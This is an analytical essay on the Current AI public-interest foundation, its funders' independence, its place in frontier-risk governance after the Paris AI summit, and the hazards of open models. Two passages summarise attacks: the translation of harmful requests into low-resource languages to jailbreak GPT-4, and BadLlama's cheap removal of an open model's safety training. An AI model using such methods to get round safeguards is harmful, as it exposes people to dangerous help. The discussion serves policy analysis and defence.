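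AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris*, by Müller and Spielkamp, welcomed the new partnership by name and called it encouraging that some of the money announced there was going to a project meant to put AI at the service of society. They objected to most of the other spending, accusing the summit of copying the American belief that countries need ever larger models and data centres, and they wanted targeted tools that use less energy. They would presumably reject the comparison with Stargate, since they think spending on that scale is a mistake. By their standard, Current AI is right to make grants for African languages, but its ambition to match the biggest companies would be misguided.

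AI Now's statement is less encouraging for Current AI, though it does not mention the foundation. Kak and Myers West, who direct AI Now, strongly supported France's effort to create open, decentralised public-interest AI, but feared it would fail unless governments also dealt with a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". A handful of firms control both the infrastructure and the routes by which AI products reach customers. If that is right, even an excellent public chatbot could go unused because people already have a rival installed on their phones.

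More money for Current AI wouldn't solve that problem. Competition law or public purchasing rules might, and Current AI's government partners have powers over both that a foundation lacks. A fund with Google among its backers is badly placed to campaign for such measures. That is probably the most serious drawback of Google's involvement, and it would remain even if Google never interfered with a grant.

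Bdeir's reply that the backers are funders and not investors answers only part of the worry. As funders, they expect no profit and presumably own no share of what Current AI builds, but they can attach conditions or decline to renew their support, and staff who know this may avoid proposals that would annoy them. Google can also benefit without a financial return, because it can use an open dataset of African speech like anyone else. The champions who endorsed the launch had interests of their own. Current AI listed one of them, Fidji Simo, as chief executive of Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board, and she later joined OpenAI as an executive.

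Current AI's decisions so far show little sign of interference. One of its first grants pays for tools to audit AI systems, which people could use on Google's products. It also chose the Swiss model Apertus for Alpha Chat, although Google publishes its own open-weight models. But these are early, low-stakes decisions, and an audit that embarrassed a core partner would be a much better test of its independence.

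The pressure may grow as Current AI tries to raise the remaining $2.1 billion. Few foundations can give hundreds of millions of dollars to one project, and governments have been slow to name sums, which leaves the AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic committed a 5 per cent stake in itself to a "public benefit fund", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). At the $380 billion valuation investors had given the company in February, the stake would be worth $19 billion, about nine times what Current AI still needs. There is no sign that Anthropic intends any of it for Current AI. But the largest new sums for public-interest work are likely to come from AI companies, and accepting their money could easily make Current AI less independent.

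## Whether the project sidestepped the governance of frontier risks

Governments started holding AI summits because they feared what frontier models might make possible, but they did very little about those risks in Paris. Did Current AI, one of the summit's main results, take the place of frontier-risk governance, the rules, tests and agreements meant to prevent severe harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control?

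### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It kept it small, with about 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The governments there, including France, agreed that advanced AI carried substantial risks of misuse and of failures of control. They also backed a scientific report on the subject.

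In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Governments agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe and wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit, according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

France invited more than 1,000 participants but gave work on frontier risks almost no room. About 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had just finished the International AI Safety Report. Bello (2025), who ran summit work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, expected them to present it in Paris. The organisers instead left it to a side event in a back room. Many of the companies had published their frameworks as promised, CSIS found, but none presented them on the main stage.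 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, described presentations that participants had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city.

Wildeford (2025) pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, had promised a framework in Seoul but had not produced it by the summit. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was among the champions who endorsed Current AI the week of the summit.

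The closing statement sets no thresholds and includes no plan to set any. In the copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025), the signatories commend the two earlier summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity".

The United Kingdom and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. The Americans gave no formal reason, but CSIS reported that they disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. So the American refusal was not a protest against the missing safety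 commitments, although people often mention it together with the British one.

### What the critics objected to

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In the statement that Anthropic published, he asked governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks, with outside evaluators involved. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, called the declaration a step backwards in a statement to Davies (2025), in *Devoid of any meaning*. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, judged the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. (RUSI is a British defence think tank, and both of its commentaries give their authors' own views.)

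Amodei, Tegmark and the RUSI commentators did not mention Current AI at all. Their complaint was about what governments had failed to do.

A few days before the summit, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described leaked slides, first obtained by Politico, about a planned "AI Foundation". The projects on the slides included linguistic diversity, tools for trust and safety, and a "global media trust" through which news organisations could bargain jointly with AI companies. Transformer called the slides and the draft summit statement "particularly out of touch" at a time when the heads of AI companies were predicting human-level AI within a few years. The same article quoted Nick Moës of The Future Society, who wanted much stronger action on systemic risks but called the public-interest platform "promising". Transformer's assessment after the event, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris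 AI Summit*, does not mention the foundation.

Wildeford, an AI forecaster, is the most useful source here because he judged both the summit and Current AI. He attacked the summit, accused France of abdicating its role, and was glad that the US and UK had refused to sign, but he called Current AI "a clearly good thing". He understood it as a foundation to help lower-income countries use AI, so his approval may not extend to the full public option that Bdeir later proposed.

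The safety critics objected to the summit rather than to Current AI itself, but their objections suggest three possible criticisms of the project. The first is that Current AI may have given the hosts a success to announce in place of safety commitments. The second is that its mandate leaves out frontier risks. The third is that the open models it supports could spread dangerous abilities that nobody can take back.

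### A success to announce

France presented Current AI as a success. The closing statement lists the public-interest platform first among the results, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* named Current AI as one of two major initiatives from the summit, along with a coalition on AI and the environment.

French spending suggests the same conclusion. France pledged €100 million to Current AI, if The Next Web's figure is right. It had also just set up a national institute for evaluating AI and its safety, but Wildeford noted that this was mainly a joint programme of existing bodies with no new resources. If France could pledge that much to Current AI, it could also have given the institute some new money.

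However, the charge also depends on whether France would have pursued safety commitments without a foundation to launch, which is hard to believe. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Macron wanted investment, and the €109 billion he announced was a much bigger success than the foundation's $400 million. The Americans were also an obstacle. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in the Times that they had insisted on a statement that left out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations, and European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections. The final text mentions the UN and the environment, so France was willing to resist on those points. France apparently did not try on existential risk, which was already missing from the 30 January draft.

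Work on the foundation also did not replace work on governance. The summit had a separate working group on AI governance, which involved 29 states and met over seven months, according to ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Summit*. The group achieved little, but there is no evidence that Current AI took its staff or its place on the agenda.

Several critics wanted summits to address both frontier risks and the public benefits of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, complained that the Paris summit lacked the safety commitments of earlier ones and that a few large companies charged "extortionate" rent for access to AI (statement in UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025)). Campos and Touzet relayed a proposal from Oxford researchers to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier risks and the other for public benefits. The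 safety report would have clearly fit in the first track and Current AI in the second.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, offers a rough test: if Current AI had crowded out frontier risks in Paris, they might have returned to the agenda once there was no new foundation to launch. They returned only as a minor topic. India made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, and Bengio's group published its second report shortly beforehand. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the US and the UK, but it set no risk thresholds and relied on voluntary measures. AI companies' new promises covered data on how people use their products and better testing in different languages. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

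The test is imperfect, because Paris may have set the pattern that Delhi followed. But a change in politics, especially in Washington, is the likelier explanation, and a $400 million fund did not cause that change.

Governments addressed frontier risks elsewhere. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for developers of the most capable models on assessing and limiting severe risks. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which was voluntary under the commitments made in Seoul. In September 2026 the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Amodei now looks to national law as well,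 and in November he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended something like this after Paris. He thought that forcing frontier risks back into a broad summit, alongside diversity and economic growth, would weaken the work on all of them, and that security risks needed their own narrower talks. If he was right, a better Paris statement would have mattered less than the critics supposed. But the delay still did harm, because models improved enormously in the nineteen months between the Paris summit and the announcement of the US–China dialogue. France deserves some of the blame for the delay, and Current AI played a part by making a summit with little substance look more productive.

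### What the mandate leaves out

The charge that Current AI omitted frontier risks is factually accurate. In its launch announcement, Current AI listed "trust and safety" and auditing among its interests, but nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The audit tools among Current AI's first grants are unlikely to be of much use for assessing frontier risks. Its accountability work could in principle extend to them, since an audit can look for any kind of fault, but the methods differ a great deal. An auditor of a welfare or hiring system typically checks whether it treats some groups unfairly or exposes personal data. Someone testing a frontier model for biological risk has to find out whether it would give a novice real help in making a pathogen, which takes biologists, secure facilities and, ideally, access to the model before its release.

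The word "safety" causes confusion here, as in the name of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a separate nonprofit that launched at the summit the day before Current AI. Its backers include OpenAI, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Star's *Tech players announce launch of safety tools for AI* (2025). It offers free, open-source tools for finding and removing harmful material, with an emphasis on protecting children. ROOST later partnered with the Canadian research institute Mila, starting with work on young people's mental resilience, and the partners plan to address violent extremism and child sexual exploitation next.

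Mozilla welcomed both projects. Mitchell Baker, its chairwoman and a member of the summit's steering committee, wrote in Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* that people increasingly saw openness as essential to AI safety, whereas at Bletchley they had treated open-source AI as a risk. Sandle (2025) reported that Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation, also cited Current AI and ROOST as signs of progress. Mozilla was partly praising its own work, since it helps to fund ROOST. More importantly, ROOST's tools address serious harms that already exist online, which are different from the harms that worried the governments at Bletchley.

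There is a good defence of the omission, which starts from a different view of which risks matter. If a few companies control AI, they can set its price, decide which languages it works in and influence the rules that govern it. Kak and Myers West feared that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race would push the public's interests aside. Some people who worry about extreme risks are also concerned about this concentration of power. In its recommendations for the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024) cited grants it had made for work against the concentration of power through AI.

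Jovan Kurbalija, who heads DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, defended the summit itself on similar grounds. In an essay that eTrade for all republished, he called Paris a success because it turned attention from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, consumer protection and the public good. He welcomed the statement's call to avoid market concentration, which he considers a growing risk. He agreed with the safety critics that safety had fared poorly at the summit, writing that to "note" the companies' commitments "falls just short of ignoring" them, but he didn't consider this a loss.

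Others shared his relief, including MacCarthy (2025) in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but called the summit a missed opportunity for governance.

Kurbalija makes a convincing case for spending money on public-interest AI, but is less convincing on why governments had to neglect frontier risks to do so. His argument depends on those risks being speculative, which was easier to argue in February 2025 than it is now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss guardrails. He also approvingly quoted Vance's suggestion that safety rules may serve big incumbents. Wildeford replied to Vance that the big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation.

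The practical part of the defence is stronger. Governments can make a company test a model or stop it from releasing one, but a grant fund can't. Some governments have built institutions for the purpose. The largest is probably the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and in 2025 put its funding at £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. Current AI's $400 million comes to $80 million a year over five years. If it gave a tenth of that to frontier testing, the extra $8 million would be useful, but it would equal only about 9 per cent of the British institute's budget. Current AI would also have to develop the expertise and gain the access to unreleased models that the institute already has.

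The comparison would change if Current AI reached its target of $2.5 billion over five years, which would give it $500 million a year, nearly six times the British budget. Governments that contributed to that total but gave their own safety institutes no new money would need to explain why.

Current AI could also help reduce frontier risks without changing its mandate. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and submitted them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 refused almost all of the requests in English, but gave usable answers to 79 per cent when an attacker could try several of these languages. Companies have improved their safeguards since, but they can't test a model properly in a language for which they have hardly any data. The African datasets that Current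 AI is paying for could help supply that data, especially if it also funded people to write the tests.

### Open models that nobody can recall

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it or switch the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Filters like those ROOST provides work when a company runs the model for its users, but people who run it on their own computers can leave them out.

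This objection has little force against what Current AI has supported so far, though it is a serious objection to publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Much more capable models than Apertus, the model behind Alpha Chat, are free to download, and the best of them are only a few months behind the leading closed models. A person planning an attack would choose one of those and gain nothing from Apertus. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the American government had considered a ban on open weights and decided against it, so these models will probably remain available for now.

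Several of Current AI's grants carry even less of this risk. Recordings of African languages don't give a model knowledge of how to make weapons, and the Amazonian project is designed to keep its data within the territory.

Current AI's plan to open up data in science and health deserves more caution, because a biology model can be dangerous without being large. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has at most 40 billion weights, fewer than Apertus. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so that the open model would be less useful for designing such viruses. Tisné's argument that small models are safer to deploy does not hold for one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens. Current AI would need a rule about which datasets it will not help to publish.

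The other concern is Bdeir's wish to match the scale of the dominant companies. Apertus is harmless as far as frontier risks go, largely because it is well behind the most capable models, and a public model that caught up with them could not be considered harmless for that reason. EPFL did not list resistance to misuse among Current AI's criteria for choosing Apertus. The omission hardly matters for a model of that strength, but a fund that hopes to support much stronger models should add misuse testing before it helps release them.
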